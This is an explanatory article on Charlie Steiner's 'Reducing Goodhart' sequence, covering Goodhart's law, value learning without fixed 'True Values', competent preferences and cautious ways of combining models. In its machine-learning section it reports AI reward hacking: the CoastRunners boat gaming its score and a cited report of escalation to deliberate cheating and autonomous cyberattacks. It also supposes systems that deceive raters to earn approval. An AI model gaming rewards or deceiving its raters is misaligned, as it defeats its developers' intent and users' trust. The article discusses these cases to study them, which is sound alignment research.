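# Value learning without "True Values": the closing posts of Charlie Steiner's "Reducing Goodhart"

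## Goodhart's law, value learning and Steiner's sequence

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart* is a sequence of five posts from 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on its sister site for researchers, the Alignment Forum. It discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they start optimizing it, and what this means for an AI that has to learn human values. The usual statement of the law assumes that humans have one fixed set of values from which the measure diverges. Steiner rejects this assumption, and his last two posts, "Models Modeling Models" and "Goodhart: Endgame", recast the law as a comparison between different models of what the same people want.

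### Goodhart's law

Steiner illustrates Goodhart's law with a school test. Suppose a school system aims to give its students a general education, and scores on a short test of 100 questions correlate well with how much they know. If the system changed its schools in whatever way raised the scores, the schools would teach the 100 answers and nothing else. Education would get worse while the scores rose, because the test is a fair measure only when nobody teaches to it.

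Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant quote that sentence in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) and say that later writers have broadened its meaning, perhaps to the point of ambiguity.

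Steiner borrows his notation from Scott Garrabrant's post "Goodhart Taxonomy", which LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* page dates to 30 December 2017. V is the true goal, and U is the proxy, a measure that has correlated with V in the past and that someone now optimizes instead. Garrabrant distinguishes four mechanisms by which U and V diverge, and his later paper with David Manheim defines them more formally.

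- Regressional: picking the option with the highest U also picks for lucky noise, so V turns out predictably lower than U suggested.
- Extremal: a very high U takes the world into a region where the old relation between U and V no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure.
- Causal: someone raises U by a route that does not run through V, like a teacher who alters the grades.
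- Adversarial: another agent with its own goals exploits the choice of proxy, like the people in colonial India who, in a possibly legendary story, bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Some of these do more damage than others. Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but on its own it is mild. If V and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores ten points above average on U will on average be only five points above average on V, but the option with the highest U is still the best bet. A reader made much the same point in a comment on Steiner's third post, and Steiner agreed that the choice itself goes wrong only when some options are noisier than others. He added that fitting curves to data creates this uneven noise by itself. The candidate curves agree near the data points but "can shoot off in different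 directions" far from them, so a search for the highest predicted score tends to pick options about which the data give the least information.

Extremal Goodhart is a more serious problem, because searching harder can make the result worse. In a toy example of Garrabrant's, U and V are correlated across ordinary outcomes, but the only possible outcomes are those with U² + V² below some bound. If we choose the outcome with the highest U from a small random sample, V will probably be high too. If the sample is large enough, the chosen outcome has the largest possible U, which forces V to zero even though the two are still correlated across ordinary outcomes.

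### Value learning and Absolute Goodhart

Value learning is the research problem of building an AI that infers what humans want and acts on it. LessWrong's *Value Learning* page traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". Dewey argued against training an agent simply to maximize a reward signal, since the reward can diverge from what anyone values. His agent starts instead with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. The agent gives each function a probability, revises the probabilities as it interacts with the world, and ranks outcomes by the weighted average:

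expected value of an outcome = sum over all i of P(Uᵢ | history so far) × Uᵢ(outcome)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed value learning at length in his book *Superintelligence*. Value learning is appealing because nobody has to write human values down.

Goodhart's law appears to undermine this plan. Suppose humans do have values V. An AI that learns from finite evidence ends up with some function U, perhaps very close to V but not identical to it, so U is only a proxy. The AI then looks for the states of the world that score highest on U. A powerful search will leave the everyday conditions in which U and V agreed, and will tend to settle where U is high and V is not. Dewey's probabilities reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the weighted average is also a function to maximize, and is only as good as the pool and the probabilities used to compute it. Greater capability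 makes the problem worse. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they think the problem is especially critical for AI.

Steiner calls this picture Absolute Goodhart because it measures the AI's values against fixed human ones. In this picture, he writes in *Goodhart: Endgame*, human values are "a nigh-infinitely hard target to hit" and missing is bad, so value learning seems doomed. The argument assumes that V exists and that optimization pressure will widen a small gap between U and V into a disaster. Steiner mainly disputes the first assumption. The second often holds, but one of his own examples shows that it doesn't always.

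### The five posts and the 2022 rewrite

Steiner has a PhD in condensed matter physics. By his own description he thinks and writes about value learning independently.

Steiner set out to write about AI designs that evade Goodhart's law, but as he wrote he became convinced that this framing was leading him to "talk complete nonsense". The sequence's title has two meanings. Steiner wants there to be less Goodhart, and he thinks this first requires reducing it in the philosopher's sense, by explaining how the law arises from the physical facts about people.

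| Post | Date | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| "Introduction to Reducing Goodhart" | 26 August 2021 | Why the usual law misleads value learning |
| "Competent Preferences" | 2 September 2021 | How people infer each other's values |
| "Goodhart Ethology" | 17 September 2021 | Cases from machine learning |
| "Models Modeling Models" | 2 November 2021 | Conflicts between models of a person |
| "Goodhart: Endgame" | 19 November 2021 | Summary, AI designs, unsolved problems |

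The first four dates come from LessWrong's listing of posts on Goodhart's law, and the date of "Goodhart: Endgame" comes from LessWrong's archive for November 2021.

On 20 August 2022 Steiner announced a "very thorough edit-slash-rewrite" of the whole sequence. He apologized to the people he had told to wait until he finished editing it "real quick". The posts kept their original dates and comment threads, so comments from 2021 now appear under text from 2022.

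A comment that seems to miss the point may be answering a passage that no longer exists. One commenter on the first post quotes a list of five things on which any inference of human preferences depends, including the state of the environment and the way one resolves inconsistencies, and objects that the list shows only that inference is hard. Steiner has since replaced the list with questions about which atoms count as part of the person and what to do if the person says different things at different times. In a comment on "Goodhart: Endgame", Steiner recalls that he never used the word "utility" in the sequence, yet the current text uses it freely. Either he misremembered or he added the word in the rewrite.

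### Preferences that predict

Steiner begins the second post by asking what evidence leads people to believe Goodhart's law. He answers that they collect stories, and that each story works as evidence because the listener can see what somebody wanted.

Steiner's example is a pool where trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought in. In his telling, the dolphins learned to hoard trash and rip it up so that one find would earn several fish. Hakai Magazine tells a similar story about a dolphin called Kelly, who would wait with a flip-flop or a plastic bag in her mouth, ready to trade. Anybody who hears Steiner's example immediately forms a simple model with a few variables: how much trash is in the pool, whether the dolphins are delivering it, and whether they got a fish. In that model the trainers want a clean pool and the dolphins want fish, and Goodhart's law describes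 what happened very well. But the listener supplied the model, and the comparison with what the trainers "actually want" is easy only because no sensible rival model comes to mind.

Steiner introduces the competent preference to say what makes such a model good. A person competently prefers two bananas to one if treating them as an agent with that preference reliably predicts their actions across a wide range of situations, especially those they are likely to meet. Even if they say they prefer two, the preference is incompetent if their answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which they read the arguments for and against, and if assuming the preference doesn't simplify the account of their other preferences.

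He suggests a way to put a number on the idea:

competence of a model = bits of predictive usefulness, over some period − bits of complexity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In an invented example, a model of a person takes 30 bits to state. If it saves 200 bits in predicting the person's next year, it scores 170. If it saves only 5 bits, it scores minus 25. The penalty for complexity prevents a model from getting the best score by listing everything the person has ever done.

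A reader asked what it would mean to violate such a preference. Steiner answered that it means leaving the preference unsatisfied, as when somebody who competently prefers two bananas gets only one. He then raised the objection that, if only prediction matters, it might be even better to infer that the person wants two bananas except when the AI hands them one, which would make competent preferences hard to violate. His response is that competence depends on how well a model explains behaviour and how simple it is, not on how often the person gets their way. Somebody who has always received one banana at a time may still be best understood as wanting two, if that explains how they have reacted to getting one.

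Steiner points out several gaps in this definition. A model contains preferences only if it represents the person as some sort of agent, and he admits that the boundary of this class of "agent-shaped" models is "somewhat magical", by which he means that drawing it should be possible but he does not know how. The model must also allow for human limits. Steiner takes no actions that would cure cancer, although some are physically possible, and it would be absurd to infer that he favours cancer. For now, deciding which actions were really open to him requires common sense. Competence is also not a measure of importance, since a person may care deeply about something they are still confused about and be consistent about trifles.

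Steiner compares competent preferences to the ideal gas law, a regularity that is useful within limits, rather than to the Standard Model of particle physics. He does not expect them to add up to a complete theory of a person, and they conflict. A wish for bacon and a wish to stay slim may both predict the same man's behaviour well. Every possible future violates some competent preference, so an AI cannot stay safe just by checking that it violates none. In many cases, though, the evidence overwhelmingly favours one interpretation of what people want. A model in which the dolphin trainers want a clean pool predicts them far better than one in which they want a pool full of small scraps. Steiner calls this a one-sided competent preference and uses it to represent cases where what people want is obvious.

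### The boat and the bricks

"Goodhart Ethology", named after the study of animal behaviour in the wild, applies the idea to machine learning. Its best-known example is the boat in the video game CoastRunners, which the AI company OpenAI described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained a system to play the game with the score as its reward. The system learned to score highest by driving in a circle and picking up the same three power-ups repeatedly, while crashing, catching fire and never finishing the race.

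Steiner's diagnosis is that the programmers were wrong about what the system would do. Asked beforehand, they would have described a boat that finishes quickly. This reading takes more interpretation than it seems to, because the programmers' choice of reward is also behaviour, and taken by itself it is evidence that they wanted a burning boat. The better model is that they wanted to win and made a mistake. Steiner calls this "a finely-tuned piece of explanation". Anyone who insists that a real preference must show up in every context can't reach this common-sense conclusion.

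In the Atari game Breakout, by contrast, a system trained on the score plays superbly, even though the score is also an imperfect proxy. Bricks farther back are worth more points, so the system will go for them first, even where a human would rather finish the round sooner. This gap between U and V does no harm because the game is too small to contain a perverse solution. Steiner doesn't expect this to be much comfort for systems that act in the real world, where there is far more room for perverse solutions.

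Steiner concludes that most of the familiar cases are like the boat's, in that people mispredicted the system and recognize the failure as soon as they see it. In such cases it does no harm to talk as if humans had True Values, his name for the fixed V. The cases have since become more alarming. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) traces reward hacking from simple exploits like the boat's to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks, and finds mixed results on whether more capable models do it more often. By Steiner's standard even the attacks are easy to judge, however hard they are to prevent, because a model of the developers as people who wanted the attacks would predict very little of what those developers do.

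One-sided preferences can't explain everything that goes wrong when an AI learns from human ratings. If a system learns to predict when people will press a "like" button, deceiving them may be the most reliable way to get a press. That still violates an obvious preference, at least once somebody finds out. But a system may also have an incentive to produce outputs that people aren't competent to evaluate, so that similar people disagree about them and small changes in wording reverse their judgments. Then, by construction, no competent preference counts against the output, "yet it still feels like something has gone wrong". Steiner attributes this feeling to meta-preferences, the preferences people have about how the AI should interpret them.

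## Why Steiner replaces True Values with competing models

People can have preferences about how an AI interprets them only if there is more than one sensible way to do it. Steiner thinks there is, and he concludes that True Values do not exist. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. The usual form of Goodhart's law compares a proxy U with a true goal V, so it applies to value learning only if people have a V.
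2. People are physical systems, and nobody can read values off a physical system without choosing how to model it.
3. Complete knowledge of a person's brain would not settle those choices. Several sets of values would still be acceptable.
4. So people have no unique V.

The first step is easy to accept because V appears in the definition of each of Garrabrant's mechanisms. The argument depends mostly on the third step.

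### From atoms to wants

Steiner describes people as collections of atoms that do agent-like things only "within a narrow band of temperatures and pressures". A full physical description of a person would list particles and forces, but no wants. To find wants, an observer has to use a model that contains an agent with options to choose from. The five choices Steiner listed in 2021 were which physical system counts as the person, the state of the environment, the method of inference, how to extend the result to new situations, and how to resolve inconsistencies. He added that different choices can give very different values.

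In ordinary speech, people make these choices without noticing, and listeners follow them without effort. When Steiner says that he likes dancing, he is using a model of himself in which a day is made up of activities such as dancing, playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says that he likes tasting sugar, he is using a model made up of brief sensations, such as feeling sandpaper or stretching his back. Both are good models, and neither is an approximation of a truer one.

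The reluctant addict, whom Steiner mentions in announcing the 2022 rewrite, is a harder case. One can say that the addict wants heroin, or that he doesn't, "without actually disputing any raw data". Suppose a man buys heroin on nine evenings out of ten, tells his family that he means to stop, and on the tenth evening flushes his supply down the toilet. In one model, he wants both heroin and his family's respect, but his desire for heroin is usually stronger. In another, he wants to be free of heroin, but nine times in ten he gives in to a craving that isn't one of his wants. If the two models give the same odds for every evening and take about as long to state, they are equally competent by Steiner's measure. Yet an AI that acted on the first model would bring the man heroin, while one that acted on the second would keep it away from him.

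More evidence might favour one of these two models over the other. If a doctor offered the man a pill that ended the craving and he took it at once, the first model would need an extra clause to explain why. Steiner accepts that evidence often settles such matters, as it does with the dolphin trainers. But part of the disagreement is about whether to count a drive as a want or a malfunction, and that is not a prediction about what the man will do. A perfect brain scan would show where the craving arises and how strongly it affects his behaviour, but not which of the two to count it as.

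Accuracy isn't enough to choose a model, because the most accurate model of a human is a physical description. Steiner points out that this leads to positions such as "the human wants to follow the laws of physics". The model must also be simple and describe the human as an agent, which requires further choices about how much simplicity to demand and what language to measure it in.

Steiner's third step, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, is that if knowing the exact state of his brain still leaves room for different inferences about what he wants, then the intuition that he has one set of True Values is no foundation for an AI. The example of the addict makes that condition plausible for some wants, but one case can't establish it for all of them. Steiner asks those still looking for True Values to specify how their favourite procedure models humans and why that way is good, and then to compare it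 with reasonable alternatives.

### Hard to find, or not there

A commenter on the introduction thought the premises proved less than Steiner wanted. The commenter took talk of values to be about a family of models, each of which treats the person as an agent with particular beliefs and desires. The commenter called it uncontroversial "but also boring" that none of these models describes anybody perfectly. The interesting claim would be that none even comes close, but the commenter said the five choices show only that a good model would be hard to find or define.

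Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against a naive picture in which people have a utility function and we grade an AI by comparing its results with that function. The big question for him was how to talk formally about misalignment without a unique standard of this kind. The commenter still found it confusing to call a framing wrong for being too difficult to apply. Steiner agreed that he needed to be clearer about what he was claiming.

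The rewritten introduction more directly denies that people have True Values hidden inside them that others merely have trouble reaching. The commenter offers a choice between one good model and none, but there could also be several, and that possibility fits the rest of the sequence best. Steiner can hardly believe that every model of a person as an agent is bad, since his second post relies on how well such models predict. The addict has two good models, and a better search would not reduce them to one.

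Another commenter accepted that preferences vary with the environment but didn't see this as a serious problem. Somebody might prefer apples in the ancestral environment, Doritos in the modern one, and simulated wafers that trigger artificial bliss in a transhuman future. The AI would only have to check which environment the person is in before choosing their food. This works if people have coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to live in. Steiner denied the first condition. When somebody offers him Doritos or an apple and he says "apple", they update their model of him rather than reading a number from his brain. Building broad values out of local ones only helps if the local ones are sound, and he sees no level at which people act like rational utility maximizers.

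A third commenter asked how V relates to coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The reply was that this idea is not a utility function and "is mostly poetry". People do have values in the ordinary sense, according to the reply, but no single function from which every deviation is bad. It compared V to "the direction all the train tracks go", an image from an essay about standards that agree in everyday cases and diverge at the extremes. The phrase has a meaning while the lines share a route, but there is no such direction after they split, and a better map won't supply one. Someone who expects long reflection to bring the lines back together could reject the comparison, but would need to justify that expectation.

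In a comment on the fourth post, a reader asked whether Steiner needed to talk about models. The reader suggested saying instead that a person has many preferences, which conflict most in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, for example, where saving several people means killing one, a dislike of killing conflicts with a liking for saving lives. The reader called this a subagent perspective, which treats a mind as a group of smaller agents.

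Steiner accepted the rephrasing but not the picture of smaller agents. A thermostat can be modeled in several ways, and reconciling those models might look a bit like bargaining, but the models aren't agents that can know about each other or negotiate. Neither are his two trolley preferences, and he isn't going to arrange a deal in which they take turns deciding. People who talk about subagents usually have in mind a couple of dozen that are mostly distinct, whereas he imagines something like 10,000 models that mostly overlap.

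The reader answered that the two of them were working on different problems, since Steiner asks how an AI will model a person and the reader studies how human motivation works. The thermostat example shows that an object can have several models without containing several agents. It helps less in deciding which models of a person should count, because nobody minds how an AI interprets a thermostat.

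### Relative Goodhart

Without True Values, Goodhart's law has to be reworded. Steiner replaces the proxy with one model of human values, and replaces True Values with other models, above all the ones that "we find obvious" when we reason in words. Under the resulting law, Relative Goodhart, making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values often makes it bad according to others. The invented examples below apply this law to Garrabrant's four mechanisms.

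- Regressional: picking the option with the highest score under one model also picks for that model's quirks, so the option will probably score lower under the others. If the quirks are independent and vary as much as the part that the models share, half of the option's lead will disappear on average, just as with U and V.
- Extremal: a very high score under one model takes the world far from the conditions in which anybody inferred the models, and small differences between them become large. A model in which people value comfort and one in which they value achievement may favour the same house and very different galaxies.
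- Causal: someone raises the score under one model by a route that does not affect the others. Steiner notes that this can happen when one model is a finer-grained version of another. An AI could stimulate a sweet taste throughout somebody's bus ride and score highly in the model made of sensations. In the model made of chunks of the day, the person is still just taking the bus.
- Adversarial: another agent exploits the choice of model. If an AI treats every purchase as a satisfied want, a heroin dealer can make his business look like a public service by creating more addicts. A model that gives weight to what the addicts say about their lives would score the same result badly.

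Replacing True Values with a second model hardly changes the mathematics. In Garrabrant's toy example, where U² + V² has an upper bound, the largest possible U forces V to zero whether V is somebody's true goal or only another model. The mechanisms require two functions and an optimizer that works on one of them. Whether V is the true goal matters only when somebody calls the outcome a failure. Two models can diverge without either being the standard, and a world optimized for the second may do just as badly under the first. Steiner restores some of the asymmetry by referring to the models "we find obvious", but that phrase is the least precise part of his rule.

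*The reverse Goodhart problem*, a puzzle on LessWrong, shows how much depends on that asymmetry. It compares V with a second candidate for the true goal, V′ = 2U − V. Wherever U and V were equal in the past, V′ had the same value too, so those cases can't be used to tell which candidate is the true goal. If an optimizer then raises U to 100 while V falls to 20, V′ rises to 180. This outcome is disastrous if V is the true goal but very good if V′ is.

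The definitions are symmetric, since V also equals 2U − V′, yet people assume that human values behave like V. One participant in the discussion of *The reverse Goodhart problem* answers that Goodhart's law concerns a proxy picked at random from those that correlated with the goal in past experience, and that such a proxy will almost certainly not correlate with the goal near the optimum. A goal like V′, which increases with U, would then be possible but very unlikely. This answer doesn't require knowing the true goal, but it does require an assumption about which combinations of goal and proxy are likely.

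Relative Goodhart needs a similar assumption. V and V′ average to U, so an AI that weighted them equally would have no reason to stop optimizing U. To stop, it would have to give low scores extra weight or have grounds for excluding V′. Steiner's complexity penalty provides such grounds, because defining V′ in terms of U and V takes more bits than defining V alone. But in a language that treats V′ as basic, V would be the more complex of the two. Steiner concedes in a footnote that his approach leaves this kind of choice open, and compares it to choosing a prior.

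*Recursive Goodhart's Law*, a post that quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a more general difficulty. Anyone who explains why Goodhart's law is bad must claim that the results are worse by some standard, and on close inspection every standard has "Goodhart problems of its own". This supports Steiner's account of how people use the law. Someone who hears about the dolphins compares the count of trash with a clean pool, which is itself only a rough measure of what the trainers care about. But the difficulty applies equally to any set of models that Steiner puts in V's place.

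### What goes and what stays

Under Absolute Goodhart, designers could check an AI's values against the True Values only if they already knew them, in which case they would not need the check. Replacing True Values with competing models removes this unusable standard, along with the idea that one exact set of values is correct and all others fail. Steiner still expects optimization to make different accounts of human values diverge, and he keeps the ordinary version of Goodhart's law for easy cases. If the programmers want the boat to finish the race under every sensible model of them, those models can serve as the True Values.

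In hard cases, nobody can take in the whole situation. People can survey every position in tic-tac-toe and picture what they want, but they understand only small parts or simple properties of the galaxy. They therefore apply rules of thumb that work well in daily life but don't always fit together. Steiner observes that this difference is hard to feel, because people want things about tic-tac-toe and about the galaxy "with the same set of emotions". Conflicts between preferences would never arise if people had a single utility function, but they are almost unavoidable if people are physical systems that can be modeled in several ways.

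The commenter who doubted the case against V also argued that Goodhart's law never depended on V's existence. On this view, the law is an impossibility result, and "when proving an impossibility, the more you assume the better". It shows that proxies are dangerous even in the best case, where a true goal exists. Without a true goal, the difficulty gets worse, "or different at the very least". Steiner's replies in the thread don't address this argument.

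The objection is a good answer to anyone who hopes that denying V removes the danger. But it relies on the assumption that a world with a V is the easier case, which is one of the things Steiner disputes. The original result was that an AI optimizing U will do badly by V. If there is no V, failure can't mean doing badly by V, so it has to be defined another way. That makes it easier to argue that the problem is different without V than that it is worse.

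### The fuzzy blob

Steiner calls the change "a huge opportunity" because, when we compare models with other models, "nothing there is unknowable". This is true of any two models written in common terms, since a computer can take a description of an outcome and score it under each. But the model made of sensations and the one made of chunks of the day have no common terms, and Steiner lists comparing preferences across such models among his unsolved problems. He also has not defined "agent-shaped", so nobody can yet list the models to compare. An AI might find a plan that scores well under ten models but badly under an equally reasonable eleventh that its designers never considered.

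Unlike the gap that Absolute Goodhart leaves, these gaps can be closed with more work. Somebody can write the eleventh model, and people can decide what to count as an agent, but no amount of work will uncover V if it does not exist. Steiner's claim holds if it means that no hidden fact about human values prevents the comparison. That doesn't mean anybody can make the comparison yet.

Steiner makes the other promise at the end of *Goodhart: Endgame*. He writes that value learning no longer has to hit "the vanishingly small target of our True Values" and need only land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". How much easier that is depends on the size of the blob. Suppose a set of values takes 20 numbers to specify, and each can vary over a tenth of its range and remain reasonable. A random guess would then land in the blob once in 10²⁰ attempts. Learning from human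 behaviour is far better than guessing, so this calculation is a poor guide to the real odds, but it shows that a blob can also be a very small target.

A defender of Absolute Goodhart can also allow a margin of error around V. The worry was always that optimization would turn a small error into a large one, and the translated mechanisms have the same effect inside the blob. The blob contains both the model in which the addict wants heroin and its rival, unless the addict's own view of his craving rules the first one out. An AI that learned the heroin model and optimized for it as hard as it could would be inside the blob, as Steiner asks, but would supply the man with heroin for life.

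A safer plan would have to do tolerably well under most of the models in the blob, and such plans can be rarer than plans that suit any one model. If half of all plans passed under each of ten models, independently of the others, only one plan in 1,024 would pass under all ten. In everyday life the models are strongly correlated, so a plan that passes under one usually passes under the others, but an AI can't rely on this when planning to rebuild the galaxy.

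## What takes the place of True Values: meta-preferences and caution

An AI can learn a reasonable model of a person and still treat them badly, as the example of the addict shows. Steiner therefore needs a way to say what went wrong without appealing to True Values. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he names three kinds of failure. An AI can model people in ways they reject, it can settle disagreements between models in ways those people dislike, or it can push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

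The first failure could happen to the addict. If he regards his craving as an illness and the AI treats it as a want, the AI has modelled him in a way he rejects, even if it predicts his behaviour well.

Steiner illustrates the second with his own liking for dancing and for the taste of sugar. An AI that added up the scores from both models might find that the total is highest if he never goes dancing and stays at home eating sugar all day. He finds it obvious that he shouldn't live like that. He also imagines an AI that breaks every tie between moral intuitions by choosing whatever leads to the most paperclips. Each decision would be defensible, since the considerations were balanced, but people would object to the rule.

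Steiner admits that these two failures aren't sharply distinct. A more detailed model of him, covering both his days and his sensations, might contain a plain preference against becoming a "sugar-hermit", which would leave no conflict to settle. But he doesn't want an AI to model him in the finest possible detail, so the AI has to know how he wants to be modelled before it can compare two plans.

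The third failure could occur if an AI altered people so that they agreed with whoever had spoken to them last. No model of them as agents would then predict much, and they would have few preferences left for the AI to satisfy or violate.

### Preferences about being modelled

A meta-preference is a person's preference about how an observer should infer, model or reconcile their preferences. For example, they may have a preference about which desires to count as their own, or which should give way in a conflict. An AI would have to infer meta-preferences from what people say and do, as it does with other preferences. Like other preferences, meta-preferences have a limited scope and can conflict.

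Steiner expects the difficulty of getting an AI to act on meta-preferences to depend on its design. A language model can represent a meta-preference as a statement about other statements, but he doubts that reading how he wants to be modelled would change how the system models him. An AI that plans with an explicit model of the world, itself included, could act on such a preference more easily, but getting it to learn any human preferences reliably would be harder.

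All this is circular, because the AI is supposed to infer preferences in the way people want, but it has to infer what they want before it knows the right way to infer. The result also depends on the method it starts with. Suppose an AI begins by treating whatever a man buys as what he wants, and gives no weight to what he says. If he complains about this, the AI will ignore the complaint too and conclude that he has no objection.

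Steiner accepts both points. He thinks that people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way, with "no deep justification needed", and that every method has to start somewhere. Even learning from humans, rather than from the evolutionary process that made them, is a choice of this kind.

These are good reasons to stop looking for a method that presupposes nothing, but some circular methods are much safer than others. In an invented example, an AI gives weight w to people's words and 1 − w to their behaviour, and uses the same weights to decide what w should be. People's words suggest 0.8 and their behaviour suggests 0.1, so at each step:

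new w = 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.7w

Repeating the step takes w to one third from any starting point. If the AI instead follows whichever kind of evidence currently has more weight, w goes from 0.6 to 0.8, or from 0.4 to 0.1, and stays there. Under this second rule, the designers' first guess determines where w ends up, and the AI finds that people approve either way.

Steiner's reasons therefore justify accepting circularity in general, but not trusting a particular AI. To justify that trust, its designers would at least have to try several reasonable starting points and see whether the results are similar. He agrees that we may need to understand the process better and make sure it "leads somewhere sensible". Since there are no True Values to check the result against, people would also have to use their meta-preferences to judge what is sensible.

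### Ten models and a meal

Steiner cares especially about one meta-preference, keeping the world inside the domain of validity of our preferences. This domain is the range of situations in which different reasonable models of our preferences roughly agree. Newtonian mechanics has a similar domain, since it works well until speeds approach that of light. A situation is outside the domain of our preferences if the models disagree completely about what a person wants in it, even if they always predict the same behaviour.

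An optimizer has a reason to leave it. Steiner imagines choosing a meal using ten models of someone's tastes. Nine rate one meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. For comparison, we can add to this example an ordinary meal that all ten models rate 7. The standard deviation in the last row measures how widely the ratings spread around their mean.

| Rule | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Choice |
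|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
| Median | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 7 | Ordinary |

Steiner favours rules that weight pessimistic answers more than optimistic ones, or that penalize spread among the answers. He doesn't want one way of modelling him to return "super-duper-happy" while other reasonable ways return "confused".

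The three cautious rules behave differently with other meals. Suppose nine models rate a dish 8, and the tenth, the only one that takes account of an allergy, rates it −1,000. The median picks this dish over the ordinary meal. The penalty for spread can be too strict. If nine models rate a dish 7 and the tenth rates it 1,000, no model rates it below the ordinary meal, but the penalty lowers its score to −191.6 and the rule rejects it. The minimum avoids both mistakes, but it lets a single model with very low ratings determine the choice.

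Steiner thinks the choice of rule depends on what the ten models are. If they were ten guesses about one true rating, each with a 10% chance of being right, the strange meal would be an excellent bet. Over many such meals the person would average 101.8, compared with 7 for the ordinary one. The right method would be to update the probabilities on the evidence and take the mean. Steiner says his talk of domains of validity would then be invalid.

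But if several models are still acceptable after all the evidence has been considered, the weights represent how people want the AI to combine the models, not how likely each model is to be true, so 101.8 is not the expected value of anything. People may want the AI to be cautious, but they could also want it to take the mean. The caution therefore has to come from the meta-preference, because plurality alone doesn't imply it.

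### The Bayesian reply

Two earlier posts suggest that Steiner's division is too simple. Demski (2019) argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that averaging can be dangerous even if there is one true value function, because a mixture of slightly wrong functions is slightly wrong. A function's weight sets the rate at which the AI will trade it against others, but doesn't guarantee that the chosen plan will satisfy it at all. Suppose the true function has a weight of 40%, wrong functions share the rest, and all scores run from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on the others averages 0.6, which beats the 0.58 of a plan that scores 1 on the true function and 0.3 on the others.

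Demski grants that plausible candidates usually overlap, which makes such sacrifices less likely. Maximizing the average would also be the best strategy if the probabilities captured everything the designers knew, but in practice they won't. The *AISC team report* (2023), on a project about milder forms of optimization, adds that the best-looking actions usually lead away from the region where designers have data. So an AI needs caution even when its uncertainty is about a fact.

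In the comments, Demski mentions an alternative: raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. With equal weights, the strange meal gets 2^0.9 × 1,000^0.1, or about 3.7, and loses to the ordinary meal. The dish with scores of 7 from nine models and 1,000 from one gets about 11.5 and wins, as it should. The rule requires non-negative scores, and Demski expects it to have problems of its own.

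Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher whose ideas Steiner draws on heavily, defends averaging. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong (2021) argues that anyone who prefers a minimum should have a reason to expect it to work better. That same reason can be included in the Bayesian mixture, where the AI can weigh it against other gains. For instance, if we distrust the rating of 1,000 because no meal is that good, we can cap every rating at 10. The strange meal's mean then falls to 2.8, and averaging picks the ordinary meal.

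Armstrong's main example concerns things that may be necessary for a good world, such as the existence of conscious minds. Suppose there are 100 candidates, 5 of which are necessary, and the AI can't tell which. If it loses one candidate, the mixture reduces the value of everything else by 5%, while the minimum counts the loss as total, because under some hypothesis it is. Once a candidate is lost, an AI that follows the minimum will give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of getting it back.

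A commenter replied with the example of a minefield. If an opponent chooses where to put the mines, a driver should plan for the worst placement rather than an average one. Something similar may be true when a powerful search selects for plans that exploit errors in the models, though Armstrong could again include that knowledge in the mixture.

It is less clear how much such knowledge helps. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong considers an agent that doesn't know in which direction its proxy errs. It maximizes the proxy, like an AI that gives equal weight to V and V′ in the reverse Goodhart problem. If it also learns that maximizing the proxy would serve the true goal worse than some default policy, it corrects for the error and maximizes something else. But as a commenter pointed out, the agent may find a different extreme policy that the correction doesn't cover.

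Armstrong's argument shows that Steiner can get cautious behaviour without giving up averaging. But it doesn't establish what standard the ratings should be corrected against. An AI can learn that ratings above 10 are exaggerated if someone eats the meals and reports back. But when acceptable models disagree about a transformed galaxy, there may be no later report that counts as the true rating, and the designers will have to choose how cautious the AI should be.

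### The claim about heavenworlds

Steiner argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that this caution would not make us miss the best future, because no "indescribable heavenworld" is hiding where the models disagree. Instead, he says, we would find "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down, which is bad" there. By an indescribable heavenworld he means a world that looks bad at first, still looks bad after long thought and with the best tools for inspecting it, and is nevertheless the best world ever.

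Steiner took the idea from an argument for the opposite view. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) argues that a world can be hellish only if it violates our values, which are derived from us by some procedure. A trustworthy AI could therefore at least tell us which value the world violates and how the procedure arrived at that value. If no such summary were possible, Armstrong asks, "how can it be a violation of our values?"

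The same argument works for heavens. If V existed, it might give its highest score to a world that nobody would ever endorse. Without V, a world can be good only according to some model of people, and people can examine that model's reasons, so no world can be secretly good. But a world on which the models disagree isn't necessarily bad, since its inhabitants might have clear preferences and like living there.

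When Steiner defended the claim in December 2022, a commenter imagined two populations that differ by one gene with a small effect on the brain. After reflection, one population believes that the people we imagine in our heads have moral value, and the other doesn't. Each would regard the other's heaven as a hell. So a slight change in the people judging can reverse their judgment, and Steiner holds that people change their moral views by living rather than by discovering truths. His claim is more convincing as a rule about evidence, which is that a very high score nobody can explain is not a reason to try the outcome and see whether it is good.

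### When every option is new

In the comments on *Goodhart: Endgame*, a reader objected that an AI may have no familiar options to choose from, "because the future is different than the past". This is especially true if we want AI to invent new technologies. An AI told to stay where its models are reliable might be unable to do so, even by doing nothing, because the world changes anyway.

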